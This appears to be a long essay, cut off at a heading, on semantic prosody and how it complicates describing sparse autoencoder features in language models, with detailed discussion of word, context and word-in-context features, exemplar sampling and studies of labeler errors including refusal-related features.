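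Their results for "give rise to" are even less negative. In the general American corpus, the phrase introduces things like "false expectations" and "considerable controversy". In the science sample, most of its 30 instances are neutral and concern things like comet tails or the color of a chemical. Louw and Chateau say there are six clear exceptions but list five, among them scepticism, color blindness and the suffering of many people. They conclude that impersonal writing "smooths" the prosody to neutral, and that the negative prosody returns when people are involved.

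This is close to what Hunston had said. Louw and Chateau nevertheless ask whether non-native speakers wrote her counterexamples, or whether the writers used "cause" for lack of an alternative. If linguists accepted such explanations without evidence, they could dismiss any exception. Louw and Chateau's criticism of her method is fairer. She didn't make clear how she selected her examples, so nobody can judge how common such uses are.

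### Experiments with readers

Corpus counts can't show how a phrase affects readers. Hauser and Schwarz tested this effect by giving people sentences that differed only in whether they used a word with a known prosody or a near-synonym without one. In the first experiment, participants read that a substance "causes" or "produces" something called "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue". The researchers had invented endocrination, so nobody could know whether it was good or bad.

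| Words compared | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| causes / produces | 405 | whether endocrination is bad | 72.9% / 48.5% said bad |
| caused / produced | 601 | how families feel about a new law, 1 to 7 | 3.0 / 5.3 |
| utterly / totally | 651 | impression of a changed man, standardized | −0.10 / 0.11 |
| lend / loan | 607 | liking for a bank's slogan, 1 to 5 | 3.21 / 2.99 |

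With "produces", participants were split almost evenly on whether the outcome was bad. With "causes", the share who called it bad was about 25 percentage points higher. The sentence offered few other clues, so this is good evidence that a reader can take an attitude from a single word.

The law in the second experiment either "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. The effect was large. Participants also rated the politician behind the law as less likely to win re-election if it had "caused" the work (3.4 out of 7) than if it had "produced" it (5.3). This may be partly because "additional work" is ambiguous, and sounds like a burden after "caused" but like jobs after "produced". If so, the verb changed what participants thought had happened, as well as how they felt about it.

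The other two effects were much smaller. Participants thought slightly less of a man who came back "utterly changed" than of one who came back "totally changed". Hauser and Schwarz treat "totally" as having no prosody, but corpus linguists have listed it as negative. If the linguists are right, the comparison may understate the effect of "utterly". A bank's slogan scored 0.22 points higher when it read "we lend more than money" than when it read "we loan more than money". "Lend", which has a positive prosody, also made the bank's customer service seem slightly warmer.

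The same associations affect what people write. Participants used more negative words when completing "The new supervisor caused …" than when completing "The new supervisor produced …". In another experiment, single heterosexual women looked at men's profiles from the dating app Tinder. They showed more interest in men whose profiles used words with a positive prosody than in those whose profiles used neutral synonyms, and less interest when the words had a negative prosody.

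These results have two possible explanations. Readers might infer that a writer who chose "cause" was probably describing something bad, or the word might simply bring bad things to mind. To separate these explanations, Hauser and Schwarz used a test in which a word appears briefly on a screen and the participant then sorts a second word, such as "happiness" or "racism", as good or bad. People do this faster when the two words match in attitude, as "love" and "happiness" do. Words with a positive or negative prosody had the same effect, even though people had rated those words as similar in pleasantness. The effect also appeared when participants sorted pictures.

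A word shown alone on a screen has no sentence around it and no writer whose intentions a participant could guess, so the result favors simple association. Readers of full sentences may also reason about the writer. The result also implies that readers must store something about the attitude with the word in memory, even if linguists need longer units to describe how writers use the word.

The experiments cover few words, and "lack" appears only as an example, without a result of its own. To estimate how many other words might qualify, Hauser and Schwarz compared people's ratings of 13,772 words with the average rating of each word's collocates. They flagged 307 words, about 2 percent, whose collocates were clearly pleasant or unpleasant and had an average rating clearly different from the word's own. The list contains only single words, so it leaves out phrases such as "set in" and "bent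 on".

### What readers can report

The participants seem to have been unaware of the influence, but the evidence for this is indirect. People rate "cause" as neutral, yet the word changes their judgments. Hauser and Schwarz suggest that people asked about the word rely on their knowledge that both good and bad things can be "caused", and not on the negative associations they have formed over years of reading. But rating a word isn't the same as explaining a judgment, and a participant who saw both versions of the endocrination sentence side by side might well notice the difference.

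Louw tested readers' intuitions with the phrase "without feeling", which people expect at the end of a sentence, as in "she played without feeling". Only one of his corpus examples had it there. Yet irony works only if readers sense the usual pattern. Louw and Chateau answer that ordinary speakers notice the effect but can't explain it. Bednarek sees a problem for linguists too, because if speakers can't report a prosody and counts of collocates aren't enough to identify it, the linguist who names it must rely partly on intuition.

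The same difficulty affects tools built from word ratings. LIWC, a program that psychologists use to analyze text, classes "cause" as a word about thinking, with no good or bad value. Tools that learn from words' contexts can do better. One list, built by counting words in tweets with happy or sad emoticons, links "cause" mainly to the sad ones. Language models also learn from words in context, so a model that describes features may well have learned such associations, whether or not its descriptions mention them.

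A phrase's usual contexts can also suggest a topic. Hauser and Schwarz cite research in which "Black" often occurred with discrimination and "African American" with equality. People concerned about discrimination gave more to organizations with "Black" in their names, and people concerned about equality gave more to those with "African American".

Someone who reads a phrase in isolation therefore fills in part of its context from memory, and people have different memories. Scientists may often see "cause" in neutral sentences, while patients mostly see it next to diseases and side effects. Hauser and Schwarz warn that if a doctor says a treatment "causes" a result, a patient may think less of the treatment than the doctor intended. Two people who describe the same snippets could disagree for this reason, and asking each what the phrase means might not reveal it.

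## What a feature may respond to: the words, the context, or both together

To find texts that separate two descriptions of a feature, labelers first need to know what the feature could be responding to. Suppose every exemplar contains a phrase, w, in its usual context, c. In the invented example, w is "sorry" and c is a refusal. At least four kinds of feature fit exemplars like these:

- A word feature is active on "sorry" in any context.
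- A context feature is active on refusals, with or without "sorry".
- A word-in-context feature is active on "sorry" only within a refusal.
- A shared-cause feature is active on something else that tends to produce both, such as the style of customer-service letters, which contain many apologies and many refusals.

The table gives an example of each combination of phrase and context, and lists the features that should be active on it.

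| | Refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | "I'm sorry, but we can't refund opened items." Word, context, word-in-context, possibly shared-cause | "I'm sorry the parcel came late." Word, possibly shared-cause |
| No "sorry" | "No, we don't refund opened items." Context, possibly shared-cause | "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday." Possibly shared-cause |

The shared-cause feature may or may not be active in each cell, depending on who is writing. A feature for customer-service style should be active on all four sentences if they come from a company's letters, but inactive when a friend writes "Sorry, but I can't come on Saturday", even though that sentence contains both the phrase and a refusal.

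The token on which a feature is most active doesn't show whether the feature responds to the word, the context, or both. Language models of this type process text from left to right, so the activation at "sorry" can depend on the request before it but not on the refusal after it. A word-in-context feature would have to respond to earlier signs that a refusal is coming, and a snippet that starts at "I'm sorry, but" omits them. A context feature may also be most active on a word that has little to do with the context. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose that function tokens, roughly words like "the" and "but", activate the features that best predict what comes next. If they are right, a feature for refusals could be most active on "but" and be mistaken for a word feature.

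Word-in-context features seem to exist. *FADE* (2025), a study of feature descriptions, mentions two features in Gemma Scope that appear to respond to one token in one specific context. In an SAE for a small one-layer model, more than a hundred features responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text, such as mathematics. Smaller SAEs for the same model tended to have one feature for a word in all its contexts, or for a context as a whole, and these features split in larger SAEs. Labelers may therefore find one word feature or several word-in-context features in the same model, depending on the size of the SAE.

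### What exemplars can rule out

An exemplar counts against a candidate only if the candidate should be inactive on that text. A single apology without a refusal among the exemplars would rule out both the context feature and the word-in-context feature. But if "sorry" never occurs outside refusals in the corpus, a word feature and a word-in-context feature are active on the same texts, and no number of exemplars from that corpus can distinguish them. Similarly, if every refusal in the corpus contains "sorry", exemplars can't distinguish a context feature from a word-in-context feature.

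Most corpora contain some exceptions, but a labeler may not see them. Suppose 5 percent of the uses of "sorry" fall outside refusals and the feature is a word feature. The probability that 20 randomly chosen exemplars all come from refusals is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So in more than a third of cases, the labeler would see only refusals. The table shows this probability for other numbers of exemplars and for rarer exceptions.

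| Random exemplars | 5% of uses outside refusals | 1% of uses outside refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A labeler would need 59 exemplars to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one exception if exceptions make up 5 percent of uses, and 299 if they make up 1 percent. The pipeline by Paulo and colleagues gives the labeler 40 exemplars.

Twenty refusals in a row are also weaker evidence for a word-in-context feature than they seem. Such a feature would produce them every time, while a word feature would produce them 36 percent of the time, so the exemplars favor the word-in-context feature by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. A labeler who initially thought a word feature was three times as likely should still consider the word feature slightly more likely.

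### Why the strongest exemplars can mislead

The calculation assumes random exemplars, but many pipelines show the labeler the strongest ones. Suppose "sorry" contributes 3 to a feature's activation, a refusal contributes 1, and the offset is −2:

| Text | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" in a refusal | 3 + 1 − 2 | 2 |
| "Sorry" elsewhere | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| Refusal without "sorry" | 1 − 2 | 0 |

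This feature is active wherever "sorry" occurs and inactive on refusals without it, so it is a word feature. But if the corpus contains at least 20 refusals with "sorry", the 20 strongest exemplars will all be refusals. A labeler shown these exemplars has no chance of seeing "sorry" outside a refusal, compared with a 64 percent chance with random exemplars.

A feature that responds to a phrase is likely to respond slightly to the context too when the two often occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one feature on data made from two known directions. When the second direction occurred only with the first, in 20 percent of the first's occurrences, the feature mixed the two, matching the second about a quarter as well as the first. This mixture reconstructed the data more accurately than the first direction alone would have. When the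 two were only loosely correlated, a high enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing, and an SAE with enough features for both directions represented them separately.

Real SAEs are probably too narrow to avoid mixing features. To measure mixing in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to trained SAEs and checked how far the old features shifted along the new directions. The shift was much larger in narrow SAEs, but even in the widest, which had 65,536 features, it was larger than chance would produce. Such mixing would give the "sorry" feature a small component for refusals, enough to change the order of its exemplars.

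Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that when researchers keep only the images that activate a feature above some threshold, a slight change in the threshold can replace many of those images and make the feature seem to mean something else.

Researchers can also generate exemplars instead of finding them in a corpus. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. On 512 SAE features, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature 89 percent of the time, and in 31 percent of cases it activated the feature more strongly than any text in a 10-million-token corpus.

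However, descriptions based on the generated texts were narrow. They fitted only 38 percent of new texts that activated the feature, compared with 71 percent for descriptions based on corpus texts, though they were better at excluding texts that didn't activate it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated texts, because they had rewarded the model for the single strongest text. But choosing more varied texts from the model's output didn't eliminate the difference.

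The model also failed to activate 29 percent of features for lists and tables, compared with 0.1 percent of features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which some features activate. If so, generating texts is least likely to help with features that depend on that context. Exemplars from the whole range of activation are less one-sided, as the "buff" feature showed, but they still can't include a combination missing from the corpus.

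### Why a model would learn each kind

A model that predicts the next token can use all four kinds of feature. A word feature for "sorry" helps because "for", "but" and "that" become more likely after the word in almost any text. A context feature for refusals helps for longer, because a refusal makes reasons and alternatives likely over several sentences, however the writer words it. A word-in-context feature is more precise than either. After a request that the writer can't meet, "sorry" probably leads to "but", while after a complaint about a late parcel it probably leads to "for" or "about". A feature for customer-service style helps to predict greetings, apologies, refusals and order numbers.

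According to *Tokenized SAEs*, single words and pairs of words recur in training data more often than any specific wider context. An SAE can therefore improve its average reconstruction by using features to represent individual tokens, even if the model's internal state also contains information about the context.

### Wording in the deeper layers

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested the common view that a language model's early layers represent words and its later layers represent meaning. If that view is right, labelers could expect word features near the input and context features in later layers. The test used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For example, "The museum is north of the river" could be grouped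 with "You'll find the museum on the river's northern side" and "The museum is south of the river".

Each of the three sentences had one vector at each layer, and the model passed if the vectors for the two sentences with the same meaning were closer to each other than either was to the third. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 passed more often in the later layers, but still often failed there on the harder of the two test sets. Even models trained specifically to compare meanings often failed when only a color, a size or the relation between two things changed.

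Rizwan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the current token from the model's internal state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. The middle layers also did relatively poorly on several tests of meaning, such as classification and retrieval. The exact word therefore became harder to identify there without the meaning becoming any clearer.

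One proposed explanation is that predicting the next token rewards reliance on surface cues, such as names, that usually go with the right answer. The results don't show that deep layers lack features for meaning, because two sentences that share nearly all their words can have similar vectors overall and still differ in one feature that responds to what they mean.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, examined SAE features directly, using 300 sentences and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. For each pair of sentences, Karne took the features active on the last token of each sentence and divided the number active on both by the number active on at least one.

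| Pair of sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| English sentence and English rewording | 0.63 |
| English sentence and reworded Russian version | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If 15 features were active on each sentence, the pairs would share about 12, 8 and 3 features. If the active features depended only on meaning, the first two pairs would share all their features. If they depended only on wording, the reworded Russian version should overlap no more than the unrelated sentence. The overlap between English rewordings stayed roughly the same from early to late layers, so a feature's depth isn't a reliable guide to whether it responds to words or meaning.

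### How many features depend on particular tokens

Several groups have tried to train SAEs that respond less to individual words. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) criticize ordinary SAEs for tending to find shallow features, such as one described as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". They start from the observation that the subject of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change.

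Their method reserves 20 percent of the features for information that should persist, and adds this term to the training objective:

−log(exp s(z, z′) / Σ exp s(z, z″))

Here z is the list of these features' activations at one token, and z′ is the list for the token before it. The sum runs over z′ and the corresponding lists from other texts in the batch, each written z″. The function s measures how similar two lists are. The term is small when z is more similar to z′ than to the lists from other texts, so training favors features that stay active through a passage and distinguish it from other passages. The term does not apply to the remaining 80 percent of the features.

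Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, using Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. In a visual map, the persistent features grouped tokens by question and by the question's subject, while features from a comparison SAE mostly grouped them by part of speech. Classifiers also identified the subject and question more accurately from the new SAE than from ordinary ones, and identified parts of speech as well or nearly as well. On Gemma, the new SAE's reconstruction explained 75 percent of the variation, compared with 76 percent for a standard SAE.

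The model therefore contained the information about context, but the standard training objective separated it out poorly. Some of the improvement is by design, because the added term rewards persistence. Replacing that term with a simpler penalty on changes between tokens lowered accuracy on Pythia by about 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the question.

Persistent features can also mislead a labeler. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, some features stayed active after the subject changed. A snippet from the later passage might contain neither the phrase nor the context that had activated the feature.

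In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many features represent something more than wording. They sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and collected ten strongly activating texts for each feature. A feature passed if at least six of its texts shared a stable meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. In a standard SAE, 17.2 percent passed, compared with 34.8 percent in one trained on averages over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens. The 83 percent that failed in the standard SAE may not all be word features, since a feature with no clear pattern would also fail.

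Features for a single word are rare under a strict definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found 364 among the roughly 295,000 features of the SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and 91 percent of those were in the first layer. To qualify, a feature needed the same complete word in at least 12 of its 20 strongest activations, and its second-strongest activation had to be at least 30 percent weaker than its strongest.

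The second condition could exclude a perfect word feature, because a feature equally active on every "sorry" would have no such gap. The definition depends on the active tokens and not their surroundings, so it could also admit a word-in-context feature that is active on "sorry" only in refusals.

Features that depend on a limited set of words seem to be much more common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), for example, 30 to 78 percent of the features ranked highest for reasoning got more than half their activation from 30 tokens, with the percentage depending on the model, layer and data. Such a feature could still require a particular context as well as one of those tokens.

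### If usage is meaning, can a description be wrong?

Someone who agrees with Firth might object that describing a phrase by its usual context is not a mistake. A language model learns about "sorry" only from how people use it. If nearly every "sorry" in its training text introduces a refusal, then refusing is part of what the word means in the model. On this view, "refusing a request" describes the feature at least as well as "apologies".

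A feature's description is a claim about when the feature is active, and people can check that claim without agreeing on what "sorry" means. The model turns any text into an internal state, and the SAE turns that state into an activation, even if the text isn't in the corpus. Anyone can write "I'm sorry the parcel came late" and measure the result. If the feature is active, the description "refusing a request" is wrong about that sentence, however rare such sentences were in training.

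Ordinary texts can reveal a mistake in a feature's description. Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version, and whose descriptions named a topic or meaning. These features failed to activate on the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in an English rewording. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often when the same Serbian sentences were written in the Cyrillic alphabet instead of the Latin one. The descriptions "this topic" and "this topic in the languages common in training" fit nearly the same exemplars, but they differ on texts that millions of people write.

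The objection is right that the literal reading has no special status. Sinclair's example of "budge" shows that the natural unit can be a word together with its usual surroundings, and a word-in-context feature may represent such a unit. Labeling that feature "apologies" would then be as wrong as labeling it "refusing a request", because each label describes only part of the unit.

Training may also never have separated the word from its context. If "sorry" and refusals always occurred together, nothing in training pushed the model to represent them separately, and the feature's response to a plain apology might be weak or erratic. An accurate description might have to be "sorry, especially in refusals", which fits none of the four candidates exactly. The difference doesn't matter as long as people use the description only on texts where the word and the context occur together. A company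 that counts refusals in its chatbot's logs could safely rely on a word feature for "sorry" if the word occurs in every refusal there and nowhere else. But if it used the same feature on customers' letters, it would count their apologies as refusals.

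## Descriptions that read the words and miss the context

People often say "with all due respect" just before they disagree with someone. Suppose a feature is active on this phrase in arguments but inactive elsewhere, as in "they buried the king with all due respect". A labeler who reads snippets with the phrase marked might describe the feature as "expressions of respect". This literal reading captures what the words mean by themselves but omits the context the feature depends on. Anyone who relied on it would look for the feature in eulogies and thank-you letters instead of arguments.

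There is a simple argument for expecting labelers to make this mistake:

1. Exemplars are short, so they often omit the context on which a feature depends.
2. Pipelines mark the active tokens, which draws the labeler's attention to particular words.
3. Labelers interpret marked words literally.
4. Therefore, labelers will often describe the words when the feature depends on the context.

Most pipelines do use short, marked snippets. Whether labelers interpret the marked words literally is much less certain.

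### What short, marked snippets leave out

Neuronpedia's settings specify 24 tokens per snippet, and Paulo and colleagues used 32. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used slightly longer snippets, with up to 18 tokens on each side of the most active token.

Snippets of this length often include what comes right after a phrase. In "With all due respect, I think the budget is wrong", the labeler can see the disagreement, but it comes after "respect" and so can't affect the activation on that word. Earlier text that the snippet omits can affect it, such as a colleague's proposal two paragraphs before. The labeler can therefore often guess the context from what follows, but can't check what caused the activation.

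Meng and colleagues also marked the snippets with two kinds of brackets, one around the most active token and the other around every stretch where the activation reached at least 60 percent of the maximum. A language model then judged whether existing Neuronpedia descriptions fitted up to 12 such snippets. Its central instruction was to "evaluate the localized property of the maximum-activation token" and not to reward descriptions of the whole sentence or the broad topic.

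The judge could consider how the marked token related to the text before it, and could use the text after it to work out what the token meant. But a topic shared by all the snippets didn't count as a consistent pattern.

The rule is reasonable because a vague topic description can fit almost any set of snippets, but it also penalizes accurate descriptions of features that respond to a topic. Suppose a feature responds to legal documents and happens to be most active on "the" and "of". "Legal text" would be an accurate description, but the marked tokens share no local role, so the judge should give it a low score.

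Meng and colleagues used the judge to select up to 48,000 descriptions per SAE, then trained a new labeler on them. The new labeler writes a description from the feature's direction, which is added to its internal state, rather than from exemplars. The marks can't affect this labeler directly, but it learned from descriptions that the judge had approved by looking at marked tokens. The same judge selected the descriptions for the tests, so a high test score wouldn't show that the labeler can describe features for topics. Meng and colleagues didn't run the judge without the marks, so the size of the marks' effect is unknown.

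### Do labelers take the words literally?

Some of the descriptions Meng and colleagues compared look like literal readings. The table shows what Neuronpedia's labeler wrote from exemplars and what the new labeler wrote from the direction alone.

| Most active token | From exemplars | From the direction |
|---|---|---|
| "forever", in varied contexts | "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | "forever" |
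| "lively", about debates, music and places | "energetic social activities and atmospheres" | "lively atmosphere" |
| "gu" at the start of unrelated words | "Gu followed by letters or syllables" | "gu- prefix" |

"Lasting, enduring, eternal states" is roughly how a dictionary would define "forever", but the feature seems to respond to that one word in any context. The mistake is that the description would also fit a text about eternity that never uses the word, not that it leaves out a context. These examples were selected, so they can't show how often labelers write such descriptions.

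An informal experiment compared two labelers on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. One read the five strongest exemplars of each feature. The other read only a separate model's short descriptions of Gemma's internal state at the most active token. The labelers disagreed strongly about a feature whose top three exemplars mentioned Redbubble, a website that prints artists' designs on demand. The labeler with the exemplars described the feature as parts of the word "Redbubble", or common function words in instructions about the site. The labeler with the descriptions called it "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns".

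The description based on exemplars mentions a context but ties it to one company. Only the broader description fits the fourth exemplar, which looks like a list of questions and answers from a honey shop. Neither description fits the seventh, a note about a software update, or the eighth, an article about an Indian bandit. So the first labeler was too specific about the words, but naming a wider context didn't produce a correct description either.

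Across the 40 features, the labeler with exemplars tended to name concrete words and categories, such as "currency symbols", while the other labeler tended to name structural roles, such as "transition points". The kind of evidence a labeler is given seems to affect whether it describes words. Both methods scored close to chance, so the experiment can't show which kind of description is more accurate.

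All these labelers were language models. No study seems to have directly tested whether human labelers interpret marked words literally. A study could take features known to depend on context and show people the same snippets with and without marks. Experiments with ordinary readers give some reason to expect literal descriptions, since readers seem largely unaware of the attitudes that phrases take on from their usual contexts. A person might sense an argument coming after "with all due respect" and still write "respect" as the description. This is a guess, though, because those experiments did not test labelers.

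### How often machine descriptions miss a context

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a count, in *DECODE*. They built a tool for checking descriptions and asked three interpretability researchers to use it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 exemplars, five from each quarter of its activation range, along with descriptions by three language models.

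The experts put each feature in one of five categories. "Missed Context" means the exemplars share a topic, domain or tone that the descriptions omit. "Missed Syntax" means the descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix or part of a word. "Noisy Activation" means the exemplars have no coherent pattern. The other two categories are for features with good descriptions and for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily.

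No expert could read all the exemplars, so each assigned a final category by hand to about 100 features. A classifier trained on these choices sorted the rest. The table shows the resulting share of all 16,384 features for each expert.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy activation | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Missed context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
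| Missed syntax | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |

The experts agree that noisy features are by far the largest problem. If so, better descriptions would help with only a small part of the failures, since most of the failing features have no pattern to describe. The percentages for missed context are much less reliable because they rest on two or three features that each expert labeled by hand.

To check the results, one of the study's authors, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, spent about eight hours labeling the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. In this reference set, 11 features (5 percent) had a missed context and 16 (7 percent) had missed syntax. The experts' labels matched the reference set moderately well, but the classifier's matched it poorly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method can identify the main source of failure but can't reliably separate missed syntax from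 missed context in individual features.

The 5 percent describes only the 233 inspected features, which aren't a random sample of the SAE. The tool recommended features for the experts to inspect, starting with typical examples of different groups, then those its classifier labeled with the least confidence, and finally those that several classifiers labeled differently. Hard cases are therefore probably overrepresented, and missed contexts could be more or less common among ordinary features.

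The categories also measure something slightly different from the mistake about "with all due respect". The experts judged whether the descriptions omitted a visible pattern. They couldn't enter new text to test whether the feature depended on that pattern, though one of them asked for this option. If all the exemplars of a "sorry" feature came from refusals and the descriptions mentioned only the word, an expert could reasonably choose "Missed Context", even if the feature was active on every "sorry".

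If a feature depended on text outside its snippets, the marked words might look unrelated, and the experts would probably call it noisy rather than count it as a missed context. A feature also counted as a failure only if the pattern was absent from the pooled phrases of all three descriptions. A single labeler, which most pipelines use, probably misses more.

Meng and colleagues provide a second, cruder estimate from a random sample of 200 features in an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. They found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the exemplars of 155 features. Neuronpedia's descriptions were inaccurate for 22 of the other 45, or about half, but Meng and colleagues didn't report how many of those 22 missed a context. Together, the two studies suggest that labelers miss contexts, but that features without a recognizable pattern are a bigger problem in these SAEs.

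One of the experts said that "surface-level patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones", although the tool had outlined recurring word sequences to make them easier to find. This is only one person's remark, but it is the opposite of what the argument for literal reading predicts.

Another expert read the word "missing" in a machine-written description too literally, found few exemplars that matched it, and rejected the description. On a closer look, the expert saw that the exemplars expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict. Kim and colleagues attribute the mistake to reading the description first.

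### Contexts that labelers notice but leave out

Human labelers may notice a context and still leave it out of a description. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalyzed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia-70M that experts had described by hand for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different descriptions. The most common, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features across 18 layers.

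Some of these features came with separate notes, which often mention a context. According to the notes, one "plural nouns" feature is active in "algebra contexts", another in "scientific contexts", and another mainly inside phrases that start with a preposition. The expert had evidently noticed these contexts, but the descriptions, which average about three words, were too short to include them. Only 70 of the 722 features had notes, and 39 of these notes contained a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". A program that copies only the descriptions would lose these qualifications.

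McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If n features share a description, a reader who knows the description still needs log₂ n bits to identify the right one. The average over all features is

remaining bits = Σ (n/722) × log₂ n

where the sum runs over the 235 descriptions. The result is 2.85 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. For "plural nouns" alone, the reader still needs log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. This one description accounts for about a third of the average uncertainty.

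Eighty-two percent of the features shared a description with at least one other feature, but a shared description isn't necessarily wrong. Of the 106 descriptions that experts used more than once, 60 applied to features in different layers, and two features that respond to plural nouns in different layers can correctly have the same description. A shared description is a problem when one feature responds to plural nouns anywhere and another responds only to plural nouns in algebra, because "plural nouns" is then too broad for the second.

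Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with a pair of features. One was active on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", while the other was active only on "state". The machine-generated descriptions seemed accurate until an expert compared the two features' exemplars side by side and noticed the exception.

McCann also proves that ordinary scores can't detect a shared description if the two features are active on exactly the same test texts and the scorer uses only the description. The scorer then makes the same predictions for both features and compares them with the same record of activity, so both get the same score. Even a score of 0.95 can't show which of the two features the description identifies.

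The proof is correct, but its condition is hard to meet. A feature for plural nouns in algebra and one for plural nouns anywhere are active on the same test texts only if every plural noun in those texts occurs in algebra. On ordinary text, a scorer given the description "plural nouns" would predict activity that the algebra feature doesn't show, which should lower the score. McCann expects features with the same description to have similar activity, and therefore similar scores, but didn't measure either.

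McCann suggests testing a description against the feature's closest neighbors. The scorer would get two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbor, and decide which fits the description better. If the description were "plural nouns", the scorer would have to guess between an algebra text and a cookery text that both contain plurals, and would be right about half the time, but with "plural nouns in algebra" it could choose correctly. With the settings McCann proposes, this takes roughly 32 times as many judgments per feature as ordinary scoring, and the paper includes no test of it.

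### Apologies that accompany refusals

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports the closest documented case to the invented "sorry" feature. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model refused to answer 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

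Kazei then recorded which Qwen-Scope features were active on the last token of each prompt, just before the model answered. Feature 14034 was active before 97 percent of the refusals. Kazei calls it an apology feature because the output tokens its direction most promotes include "Sorry" and "Oops". But these words never appeared in the model's answers. Even when Kazei pushed the model's internal state along the feature's direction, no answer began with either word. Pushes of the same size along another feature's direction reliably made answers begin with "As".

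Someone who took the name literally would expect the feature to be active on apologies, and would miss its activity before refusals that contain no apology. The activation at the last token of the prompt can't be a response to an apology in the answer, because the model hasn't written any of the answer yet.

This isn't quite a labeler misreading exemplars, because the name comes from the tokens that the feature promotes, and Kazei noticed the mismatch. "Refusals" may not be the right description either. Kazei ranks seven features associated with refusals by how well they distinguish refusals from wrong answers, and the apology feature comes last. The fourth was also active before about half of the wrong answers. The apology feature could represent a formal or regretful tone that often goes with refusing. The SAE is also an imperfect fit, since its developers trained it on the model before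 instruction training, and it reproduced only half of the variation in the states that Kazei studied.

A clearer example would be a feature whose exemplars are all apologies and which a labeler describes as "apologies", but which tests then show to respond to refusals. No published study seems to document such a feature. Researchers usually start from refusals and look for features that are active on them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with hacking into computer systems" and selected features by how often and how strongly they were active on its tokens. This favors features that stay active throughout the reply over one that is active only on "sorry". But the reply contains both an apology and a refusal, so it can't show whether a feature needs both.

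Earlier studies sometimes detected refusals by matching replies against a list of set phrases, according to *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). If the listed phrases are apologies, the method will miss blunt refusals, so the collected texts will make apologies and refusals seem more closely linked than they are.

How closely apologies and refusals are linked depends on who wrote the text. People often soften a refusal with an apology, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that roughly half the language models it tested apologized little or not at all when they refused. Exemplars written by those models would include many refusals without "sorry", and a labeler who saw them would be less likely to describe a refusal feature as "apologies".

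Apologies also occur outside refusals. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined replies to users who had disputed something a model said. About 33 percent contained an explicit apology, and 59 percent of those still maintained the original claim, compared with 68 percent of the replies without an apology. A labeler who took "I apologize" as an admission of error would be wrong about most of the replies that contained an apology. Apologies also became more common as the challenges became stronger, from 22.5 percent of replies after mild challenges to 42.4 percent after strong ones. A feature active on these apologies might be responding to the user's challenge, which could be too far back to appear in a short snippet.

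The text used to train an SAE also matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small chat version of Qwen 1.5, compares SAEs trained on web text with SAEs trained on chat data. In the web-text SAE, the feature most related to refusal was coarse and worked poorly for steering (changing the model's output by raising or lowering a feature). The SAEs trained on chat data were better at finding relevant refusal features. A labeler working with the web-text SAE might have no precise refusal feature to describe, however much context the snippets included.

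### When a corpus supplies the context

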